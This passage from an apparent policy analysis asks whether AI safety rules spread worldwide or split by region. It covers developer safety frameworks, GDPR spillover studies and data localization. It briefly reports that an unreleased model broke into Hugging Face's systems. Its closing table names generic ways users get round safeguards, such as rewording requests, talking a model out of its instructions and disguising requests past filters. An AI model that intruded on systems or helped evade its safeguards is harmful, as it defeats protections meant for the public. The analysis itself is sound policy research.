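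The US and China also compete through training programs. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes an American-sponsored center in Burkina Faso that teaches digital skills built on American technology, and a Chinese college where trainees from Indonesia and Laos learn about automation and China's perspective on AI. These programs may influence which products people later buy, but they are not yet evidence that the recipient countries have adopted their sponsors' safety rules. The EU has less technology to export. According to Euronews' *US vs China* (2026), it wants to depend less on both rivals but lacks the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models to compete on equal terms, so a company that follows European rules may still need American hardware.

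### What each view expects to see

Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants a chatbot for its customers. If rules stay local, an American developer sells the bank the same model it sells in Paris, with a filter for Indonesian law. If the world splits into blocs, the bank chooses between an American package of chips, cloud service and model and a Chinese one, each with its own safety tests and content rules.

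| Question | Local settings | Separate blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Who serves the market? | The same developers in most countries | Different developers in each bloc |
| What differs by place? | Filters, features and content rules | Also chips, cloud providers, models and technical standards |
| What causes the difference? | Companies find it cheap to adapt | Governments close markets or cut off suppliers |
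| What would count against the view? | Companies apply a strict local rule worldwide although a filter would do | Customers in rival blocs keep using the same models and suppliers |

A government can punish companies for obeying a rival bloc without necessarily splitting the market. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission warned technology companies against censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments. A company can comply by applying the foreign rule only abroad, which it would do anyway if rules stay local. It has to choose between markets only if its home government objects to what it does in the rival's territory, or if the rival demands control over users elsewhere.

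Local settings can also give way to separation over time. Woods warns in *Litigating Data Sovereignty* that if companies and courts do not accommodate states' legitimate claims over cloud services, states will enforce those claims by taking physical control of local networks. According to the 2006 blog post *Sovereignty/jurisdiction in cyberspace*, Wu said that because some countries wanted an open internet and others a closed one, he "wouldn't be surprised if we saw an Internet version of the Cold War".

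The bloc view assumes that governments can control the companies at the hubs and that the hubs are hard to replace. Huq questions both assumptions. A company with enough market power and business in enough countries may resist its own government, and new technology can make it possible to bypass a hub. Every use of a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to build a substitute. Farrell and Newman acknowledge that networks can change in the long run, but expect existing ones to resist disruption for years.

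Open-weight models are a hard case for this view. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, though access to chips can still be restricted. Buyers can also train away political refusals, which weakens the fear that Chinese models will spread Chinese standards, but buyers who don't would pass the refusals on to their users.

### Regulators that learn from one another

Crum expects regulators to copy what works from one another, and he rejects the idea of a contest in which one standard wins or several harden into blocs. His expectation draws on experimentalist governance, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of how independent governments handle a common problem when nobody knows which rules will work. Rules may converge on methods that prove effective, but they can stay different where conditions differ. Crum places this theory and the Brussels effect at different points on a spectrum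 of how far the EU leads.

In the near term, companies would largely use different settings in each market. Crum thinks that most AI products are easy to vary by market, and that customers can switch models more easily than they can leave a social network. Over time, the settings should grow more alike as regulators borrow from each other.

He finds signs of experimentation within the AI Act. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while an office of the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, and either approach may work better. Companies and experts who also know other markets contribute to the codes of practice for these models. European standards bodies, which write the technical details for high-risk systems, already coordinate with their counterparts abroad.

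The theory depends on governments sharing broad goals, such as safety and innovation, even if they pursue them differently. As evidence that they do, Crum cites a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI from a Paris summit in February 2025. China and every EU member state supported it, but the United States and Britain refused to sign, so the split was not between democracies and China. Crum concedes that cooperation has since become harder, because the US government identifies closely with its technology companies and DeepSeek's success has made China less interested in cooperating on regulation.

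Governments can also use the same word for different goals. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank whose "content safety" category covers sensitive politics, including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. European regulators could learn from the benchmark's methods but would not want its definition of a safe answer. They also note that China and the United States are both considering how to protect children from harmful content, an area where borrowing would be easier.

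Huq also expects governments to settle on some common solutions without European leadership, but only on less important questions, because the conflict between the United States and China will prevent agreement on the rest. The two forecasts would differ on tests for whether a model can help make a biological weapon. If Crum is right, regulators would be likely to copy the best tests from one another, whereas Huq's forecast implies that they will do so only if neither Washington nor Beijing thinks that sharing them gives away an advantage.

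## The view that developers' own frameworks become the common standard

Regulators may mainly be adopting what AI developers already do. On this view, developers wrote frontier safety frameworks before any law required them, and lawmakers then made the same practices compulsory. If so, developers had settled much of their default global policy before the EU or California legislated, and the new laws changed less than they appear to.

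### Who acted first

The company dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from the entries *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Most of the government dates come from CSIS.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Published its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
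| October 2023 | President Biden | Signed an executive order on AI safety |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Published its first Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published its first Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Signed the Seoul commitments |
| September 2024 | California's governor | Vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models |
| July 2025 | The EU | Published its code of practice for GPAI models, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act |
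| September 2025 | California | Enacted SB 53, a lighter law |
| December 2025 | New York | Enacted the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 |

In a post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for this sequence. It had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would match one another's safeguards and governments would draw on the results when they wrote laws. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and that the principles behind all three helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also treats company frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Neither Anthropic nor the two researchers drafted the laws, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the drafters' testimony would be.

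Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have been responding to governments' attention as well as to Anthropic's example. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic did, and four days before the Seoul summit. OpenAI published a month after an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England. The idea also did not start with a developer. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI traces responsible scaling policies to a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

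### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to set their own safety frameworks, as a few developers already had. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, as well as Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, also signed. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and CSIS counts 20 in all.

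The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most capable models. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Both promises were voluntary, and there was already reason to doubt that developers would keep such promises. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

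Zhipu's signature did not commit China's government. On the summit's last day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work toward shared risk thresholds, and the law firm Freshfields notes that China was not among them. METR later found twelve published company frameworks and compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They came from developers in the United States, Britain, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu, Mistral, IBM and Samsung had all signed in Seoul, but none was on METR's list.

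### From company practice to law

CSIS finds that American states passed bills that mirrored what companies already did and dropped those that went further. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and California's governor vetoed it after companies objected. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed that provision. They also removed mandatory outside evaluations from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept them in its law. Companies therefore shaped these laws through their existing practices and by opposing duties they had not already taken on.

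Even so, CSIS calls the process "coevolution" and rejects the idea that influence ran one way. Most state bills identify the largest models by a threshold of computing power that came from Biden's executive order, and EU negotiators used the same order as a reference point. Many people also worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was vice chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after the veto.

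The texts share so many authors and advisers that their similarity is weak evidence of who influenced whom. A better test is whether a company later accepts a duty it had rejected, as OpenAI did with manipulation under the influence of the EU code. In April 2025, OpenAI left persuasion out of its *Preparedness Framework* because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The EU code covers large-scale manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document meant to satisfy both the EU code and SB 53, and made harmful manipulation one of its four risk categories.

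The change was modest. OpenAI set three tiers of capability for each of the other categories, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The same document defines a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures California uses. OpenAI combined a European risk category with a Californian threshold, much as Bradford would expect of a company that answers to several strict governments.

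OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their own frameworks separate from their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from its policy. A government can therefore change what the companies file with regulators without changing their voluntary policies, which the companies can revise themselves.

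### Why a developer would keep one framework worldwide

A developer gains little by varying its safeguards against biological weapons from country to country. The model's parameters contain the knowledge that could help someone make a virus, wherever the servers are. If the developer blocked such help in Germany but not in Brazil, a group in Brazil could still use the model to make a virus, which could spread to Germany. A thief who copied the parameters could run the model anywhere.

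Developers also do most of their testing once, before release. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate the most a determined attacker could get from it. The result would be the same wherever the model was launched. Some tests are also slow, which makes repeating them for each region unattractive. Anthropic reports that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies end.

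A single framework also gives staff one rule to apply. Anthropic wanted its policy to make employees treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and it has a process for them to report breaches. Insurers and business customers would presumably find one account of a model's risks easier to check than three.

These are reasons to have the same framework everywhere, but a weak framework would be just as easy to apply worldwide as a strict one.

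### What happens when rivals are less careful

A company that wrote its own rules can also relax them, and competition gives it a reason to. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a clause for this situation. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

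- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) contrasted the revised framework with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk, and reported that safety experts were divided over the changes.

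Under the last condition, the rival's safeguards set the minimum. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. The real limit is therefore OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk. A second unsafe model might add risk by reaching more users or giving better help, but OpenAI could reason that it adds little risk because anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it from the first.

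Anthropic's strongest commitments apply when it has a lead or when its rivals are careful. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying its own model if necessary.

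Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to. It also promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but does not commit to delaying a model while it does so.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is milder. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. This supports common rules but does not in itself permit Google to relax its own.

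### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic made the largest retreat. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

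Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that many users getting round a model's safeguards posed a greater biological risk than an employee stealing the model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

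In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" capability levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical threshold. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. Anthropic had removed some of its protection against insiders about a year earlier, so competition has not pushed every framework in the same direction.

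OpenAI's 2025 framework stated that the company expected to update it before any model reached "Critical" capability, the highest level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, when it disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks after the disclosure, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thought developers should need before continuing to train such models, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

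A framework also depends on the people who apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The companies' reply

Anthropic defends its retreat as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gave up a firm commitment because of this forecast, which it concedes has not yet come true.

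Anthropic also argues that some of the old commitments had become hard to apply or impossible to keep. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that the risk was high either. At higher levels, the necessary security might be beyond any company. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organization RAND that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

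Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. It also issues a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The goals are not binding, but they have led to some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early.

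Companies have also held back models when no law required it. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, and in September Google temporarily withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Competition had not made restraint impossible, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision and another company might have decided differently.

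Both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask governments for rules that bind all AI developers. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements and compatible international standards. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants American states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt. This strategy fits the view that company practice becomes law, but it also implies that voluntary frameworks are not enough. If a company will keep its strictest promises only when its rivals do the same, those promises depend on rules that bind the rivals too.

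### Why a common framework may still be weak

The measures found in every law and framework are those that nobody blocked. CSIS calls them a "minimum common denominator" and cites poor marks for what companies do in practice. In a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 34%. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse.

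Companies' frameworks can also take the same form but differ in substance. Two developers may both publish thresholds, test their models and describe their safeguards, while one stops at a level of risk that the other accepts. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. Most of the American laws leave that judgment to the developer.

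A law that only requires a company to publish a framework and follow it would give legal force to whatever the company wrote. Under such a law, Anthropic could have replaced its 2025 commitment with the weaker 2026 one and complied both before and after the change.

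## What privacy law and data localization show about company behaviour

Researchers have tested the Brussels effect most thoroughly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as the user's consent, to collect or use personal data. Users can ask a company what data it holds on them, require it to correct mistakes or delete data it no longer needs, and take a copy to a competitor. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

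The GDPR covers businesses operating in the EU, wherever their users are, and businesses elsewhere that target people in the EU. It generally does not cover an American company's dealings with a user in America. A company that gives that user European rights anyway is behaving as Bradford's theory predicts.

### What American websites promised their users

A company's privacy policy is public, though outsiders can rarely see how the company handles data. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from late November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 of the most visited sites in the United States, all run by companies outside the EU, and 336 popular sites in Germany and Britain for comparison. Frankenreiter collected the versions that American visitors would see.

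Software then measured how long each policy was, how much of its text was new, and how much of its vocabulary had come into use with the GDPR. Between early April and early July 2018, the average American policy grew by 17%, to 3,973 words. Half of the American sites added at least 10% new text in those months, compared with about 6% over the previous winter, so the law clearly had some influence. But the European policies grew by 60%, and more than a third of the American sites added nothing.

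Some companies wrote separate policies for Europe and the United States. Amazon rewrote its European policies three days before the law took effect and left its American one unchanged. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, posted a new policy on the German version of its site but did not change its American one. Among 67 services with both a European and an American policy, the share of new text was on average 13.7 percentage points higher in the European one.

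A company can also show everyone the same policy and still give them different rights. Pinterest showed American visitors a policy that listed the rights to see, correct and delete their data, but reserved those rights for users in Europe. Software that only measures new text would count this as European rules spreading to America.

To find out who received the rights, Frankenreiter compared hand-coded privacy policies from 150 American and 96 European sites, using the versions from April and October 2018. The coders checked each policy against nine GDPR requirements, seven on user rights and two on the legal grounds for collecting data. They recorded whether the policy met each requirement for everyone, only for Europeans, or for no one.

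The European sites' average score rose from 1.57 to 6.13 out of nine, which suggests that the scale measured what the law had changed. In October, the American sites averaged 2.98 for European users and 1.23 for American ones. Of the 150 American sites, 52 promised Europeans more than half of the nine items, but only 10 promised Americans as much. Some of the benefit spilled over to Americans, as 44 sites had improved their terms for them since April, while 10 had made them worse.

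These results measure what companies promise in their privacy policies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own policy, which gives companies a reason to keep to it. The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies gave Europe-only rights to other users without saying so in their policies. A more serious limit is that a policy may not mention changes to a website's design. Frankenreiter also had no comparison group of sites that the GDPR could not have affected, so he inferred the law's effect from the timing of policy changes and how closely they matched its requirements.

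### To save money or to please customers

A company may apply a strict rule everywhere because a second version would cost too much, because customers elsewhere want the stricter product, or because it wants a better reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung include the first reason in their comparison of costs, and Frankenreiter calls only that one a "cost-based" California effect.

He gives the example of a company that makes plastic widgets and sells them in two countries, one of which starts to require steel. If making both kinds would need a second factory, the company may switch entirely to steel, even though customers in the other country would rather have cheap plastic. But if many of those customers prefer steel and will pay for it, the company would sell it to them however cheap a second factory was, and an outsider could not tell this decision from the first.

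A strict policy is likely to last longer when a company adopts it because it has only one factory than when it adopts it to please customers. The company with one factory cannot easily return to plastic, while the other can change course when its customers' tastes change or the strict rule becomes more expensive to follow. Airbnb shows how easily an online company can change course. In April 2018 its American policy let any user ask it to erase personal information. By January 2019 the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions."

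Even if customers already wanted stronger privacy, companies may have had reasons to wait for a European law before offering it. Frankenreiter suggests that a law can make a vague promise credible, much as a certificate does, or make people abroad notice a problem they had ignored. A company that has already paid to build a deletion system for Europeans may also find it worthwhile to offer it to other customers, even if it would not have built the system for those customers alone.

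To see which motive mattered more, he looked at the 70 American sites that had strengthened protections for at least some users. If the cost of a second version mattered most, sites with many European visitors should be more likely to give all users the same protections, because they have less business elsewhere to lose. Smaller sites should also be more likely to do so, because the fixed cost of separating users is a greater burden for them.

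He found neither pattern. The share of European visitors made no statistically significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to apply one standard. In his model, an online shop with 10% of its visitors from the EU had about a 24% chance of applying one standard if it had 22 million visits a month, and a 40% chance if it had 113 million. For a dating or adult site with 22 million visits a month, the chance was 81%. Such sites are no harder to divide by region than a shop, but their users have more reason to worry about privacy.

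It is less clear why size should matter. Frankenreiter suggests that people may worry more about their data when a powerful company holds it, or that the largest companies wanted to persuade American regulators that no new law was necessary. He found no link to European visitors, but with only 70 sites, this is weak evidence that the cost of separation did not matter. The result for size is harder to reconcile with the cost explanation, because it is the opposite of what that explanation predicts and held up in every version of his analysis.

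An AI developer that adopts a European safeguard worldwide to reassure customers or regulators could likewise withdraw it outside Europe once the pressure has passed.

### Evidence that European rules did spread

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) studied what websites did rather than what they promised. They counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018. Most web pages load some content from other companies' servers, such as an advertisement, a video or a tool that counts visitors. Each time, the outside company can learn something about the visitor, and if it places a cookie on the visitor's device, it can recognize that device later.

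They divided the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site had a European audience. The table gives their estimates of the immediate change when the GDPR took effect, after allowing for earlier trends.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
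| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect, since these sites had no legal duty to change. The effect was small and brief. The sites had been contacting about 15 outside domains each, so a fall of 2.2% means roughly one fewer domain for every three sites. By mid-November they were contacting far more domains than just before the law. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level, then fell again in October. Peukert and colleagues suspect that the October fall was related to new versions of Safari and Firefox, which blocked tracking cookies.

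Some of these owners may also have thought the law could apply to them. The researchers inferred each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, so a site in the last row could still have had a few European visitors. They also note that the GDPR's reach was very uncertain in 2018. An owner who removed a tracker because the law might apply was guarding against a legal risk rather than avoiding the extra cost of two versions.

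Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Kevin Davis, law professors at New York University, found much more uniformity. For *Filling the Void* (2024), they hand-coded and compared the privacy policies on companies' American and European websites. Of the 177 companies in the sample, 75% used exactly the same policy for American and European users, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with both professors.

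The results fit the view that companies extend European rules to Americans when having different standards within one company is costly, but not the view that companies feared a fine if someone later applied the American policy to a European. Companies were more likely to offer Americans a protection if it was cheap to provide.

The strongest predictor was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that lawyers and compliance staff carry standards from one office to another. In the interview, Marotta-Wurgler says that complying matters more to an American office when its European colleagues insist on it. Another possible reason is that a European office brings more of a company's activity under the GDPR, whose territorial limits the courts have not fully settled.

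### How these findings can all be true

The 75% figure is compatible with Frankenreiter's finding that only 10 of 150 American sites gave Americans most of the European protections, because a company with one weak policy for everybody counts toward the 75% but not the 10. Of Frankenreiter's 150 sites, 58 treated Europeans better and 92 (61%) did not. Many of those 92 promised little to anyone. *Contracting for Personal Data* (2019), an earlier article by Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, found that compliance with the GDPR varied from market to market, and Davis says in the interview that compliance is imperfect even in the EU.

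The studies also disagree less about cost than they seem to, because they mostly deal with different costs. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's finding that companies extended the protections that were cheap to provide concerns the cost of applying the strict rule everywhere. Frankenreiter mainly tested the cost of maintaining a second version, and found little sign that separating users was expensive. A company may therefore tell all its users how to request a copy of their data, because few will ask, yet offer deletion only in Europe, because it earns money from the data it keeps.

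The two studies also appear to conflict on site size. Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to apply one standard, whereas Peukert and colleagues found that the changes came mostly from less popular sites, with little change among the world's top 1,000. But even the smaller sites in Frankenreiter's sample were among the most visited in America. The typical site in Peukert and colleagues' study ranked below 150,000th in the world, and its owner may have had nobody to build a second version. For such owners, the cost explanation could hold even if it fails for large companies.

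Frankenreiter expects rules on structure and design to spread beyond Europe more easily than user rights, because a company can easily limit a right to Europeans with a sentence in its privacy policy, but has to rebuild part of its website to load a tracker for only some visitors. However, he also cites a study by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues which found that many websites set cookies differently for Europeans, so design rules do not always spread.

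For AI, this suggests that terms of use, consent notices and deletion rights will often differ by region, while changes to the model itself are more likely to apply everywhere, as Anthropic's watermark does. The leading AI developers resemble the large companies in these studies more than the small ones, so they can afford a second version.

Counting websites may also understate how many people the European rules reached. Four of the five largest online services adopted a GDPR-style policy worldwide, and they have far more users than most of the other sites combined. In a ProMarket article, Frankenreiter calls Google's and Facebook's decisions outliers and warns against judging an industry by them. He is right about the typical company, but in an industry where a few developers serve most users, the outliers may determine which policy most people get.

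### What Google and Facebook changed

In *Our preparations for Europe's new data protection law*, Google privacy lawyer Malcolm (2018) described a commitment to comply with the GDPR across the services Google provides in the EU, which is more limited than the announcement's reputation suggests. Yet Google rewrote the privacy policy that all its users see, and published the same post on its blog for India (Google, 2018). The new policy explained more clearly what data the company collects and how to manage, export or delete it. More than three-quarters of the text that American users saw that July was new.

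Two senior Facebook lawyers, Egan and Beringer (2018), announced in *Complying With New Privacy Laws and Offering New Privacy Protections to Everyone* that everyone on Facebook, wherever they lived, would review how the company used their data and make choices about it. According to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Facebook Expands GDPR Privacy Protections Outside Europe*, there was "nothing different about the controls and protections" that Facebook offered around the world.

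At least one Facebook setting differed by region. MacRumors (2018) reported that face recognition would be off by default in the EU and Canada, where users could turn it on. In the United States, Facebook had said that it would use the technology only if people turned it on, but according to a government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, it was already on for many of them. The complaint was part of a case that Facebook settled in 2019 for $5 billion, so Facebook was penalized under American law for breaking a promise that the law had not required it to make.

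In the same month as its announcement, Facebook confirmed that it would also move most users' contracts from its Irish subsidiary to the American parent company. Until then, everyone outside the United States and Canada had agreed to terms with the Irish subsidiary, which put them under EU law. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reported that from May only European users, about 370 million people, would stay on the Irish terms, while 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would be moved. LinkedIn planned a similar change.

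Facebook replied that it applied the same protections everywhere, and that it was moving the users because EU law requires specific legal wording in notices. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Reuters that the company would apply the EU law worldwide "in spirit." Both parts of Facebook's reply could be true, and a user in Nigeria might notice no difference in the settings. But under the new terms that user could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or sue in an Irish court, and Facebook would no longer risk a European fine over how it treated them.

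A company can therefore adopt a foreign rule as its global default while making sure most of its users cannot enforce it. The same could happen with AI safety policies. If a developer voluntarily follows the EU's code of practice in every country, people in India benefit only for as long as the developer chooses, because the European Commission has no duty to protect them.

### When data must stay in the country

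Data localization laws require companies to store or process data inside a country. If China and Russia each require their residents' data to stay within their borders, no single data center can satisfy both, so a company cannot adopt the strictest rule as its global default. It has to build separate storage or leave a market. It is unclear how much else moves with the data, such as the power to decide who sees it or how the product behaves.

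In February 2018, to comply with China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law, Apple handed operation of iCloud, its online storage service, for mainland Chinese accounts to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Chinese authorities who wanted a user's iCloud data previously had to go through the American legal system, but now they could use their own. In 2021 the New York Times reported that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers, and that Apple had given up the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China would not allow it. Apple said it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security.

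Apple did not change the design of iCloud or its phone software, and it left accounts registered in other countries where they were. It treated the Chinese rule as a regional exception, which affected the security of the service as well as its location.

The United States government demanded more of TikTok than local data storage. From 2022 TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, sent its American traffic through servers run by the American company Oracle and set up a separate unit to control access to the data. American officials still objected that ByteDance could influence the recommendation algorithm, the trained system that picks which videos each person sees. The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business also prohibited the two from cooperating on the algorithm after the sale.

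In January 2026 a new joint venture with a mostly American board took over TikTok's American operations, except for advertising and online shopping, which ByteDance's side kept. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each received 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture is responsible for protecting American users' data and retraining the algorithm on it in Oracle's cloud. It also has the final say on content moderation and safety policy in the United States. The American algorithm began as a licensed copy of ByteDance's, and critics in Congress questioned whether the license violated the ban on cooperation. Control of safety decisions and of the algorithm's further training moved along with the data, though the original design came from China.

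AI developers have so far mostly moved only data. In February 2025 OpenAI began to let business customers store their ChatGPT conversations in Europe, and it later added Japan, India and other countries. The model may still process those conversations on a server in another country unless the contract rules this out. In February 2026 Anthropic began to let customers of its programming interface restrict processing to the United States for 10% more than the usual price. That surcharge gives a rough idea of what it costs to restrict where a model runs, without changing the model itself.

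Under all of these options, customers in Munich and Tokyo get the same model. Staff at the developer's headquarters decide what it refuses, how it is tested before release and what the safety framework says, and those decisions apply to both cities. A government that requires local storage gains some protection against foreign access to its citizens' conversations, but no say over what the model will help them do.

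DeepSeek's models also show that where data is stored doesn't determine how a model behaves. The company stores its chatbot users' data in China, and in January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, so an Italian company can run one on its own servers and send nothing to China. Unless that company retrains the model, the model's answers still reflect the choices DeepSeek made in training.

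Localization could still affect safety indirectly. Developers look for misuse by comparing suspicious conversations across accounts, and someone planning a cyberattack may use accounts in several countries. If each country's law barred those conversations from leaving the country, the developer would have to search each country's data separately and might miss the connection between the accounts.

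## Whether a model's safeguards can differ by region

Storing data locally does not change how a model behaves. A developer that wants its model to behave differently for German users must introduce the difference at some stage between collecting the training data and delivering the answer. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that the later the developer does this, the less work it has to duplicate.

### From training data to geoblocking

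| Layer | What differs by region | Cost of a second version | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model has learned | Up to a full second training run | Supply the missing information themselves |
| Safety training | Which requests the model refuses | A shorter training run and a new round of tests | Reword the request |
| Separate weights (parameters) | Which model answers | Chips to run both models | Pretend to be elsewhere |
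| Sampling of words | How the system draws each word from the likely ones | Very little | Edit the text afterwards |
| System instructions | Hidden text at the start of a conversation | Almost nothing | Talk the model out of them |
| Input and output filters | Which messages the system blocks | Little, once the filter exists | Disguise the request |
| Account checks | Who may use a feature | Verification, and customers who give up | Borrow or fake an account |
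| Geoblocking | Where a feature works | Almost nothing | Use a VPN |

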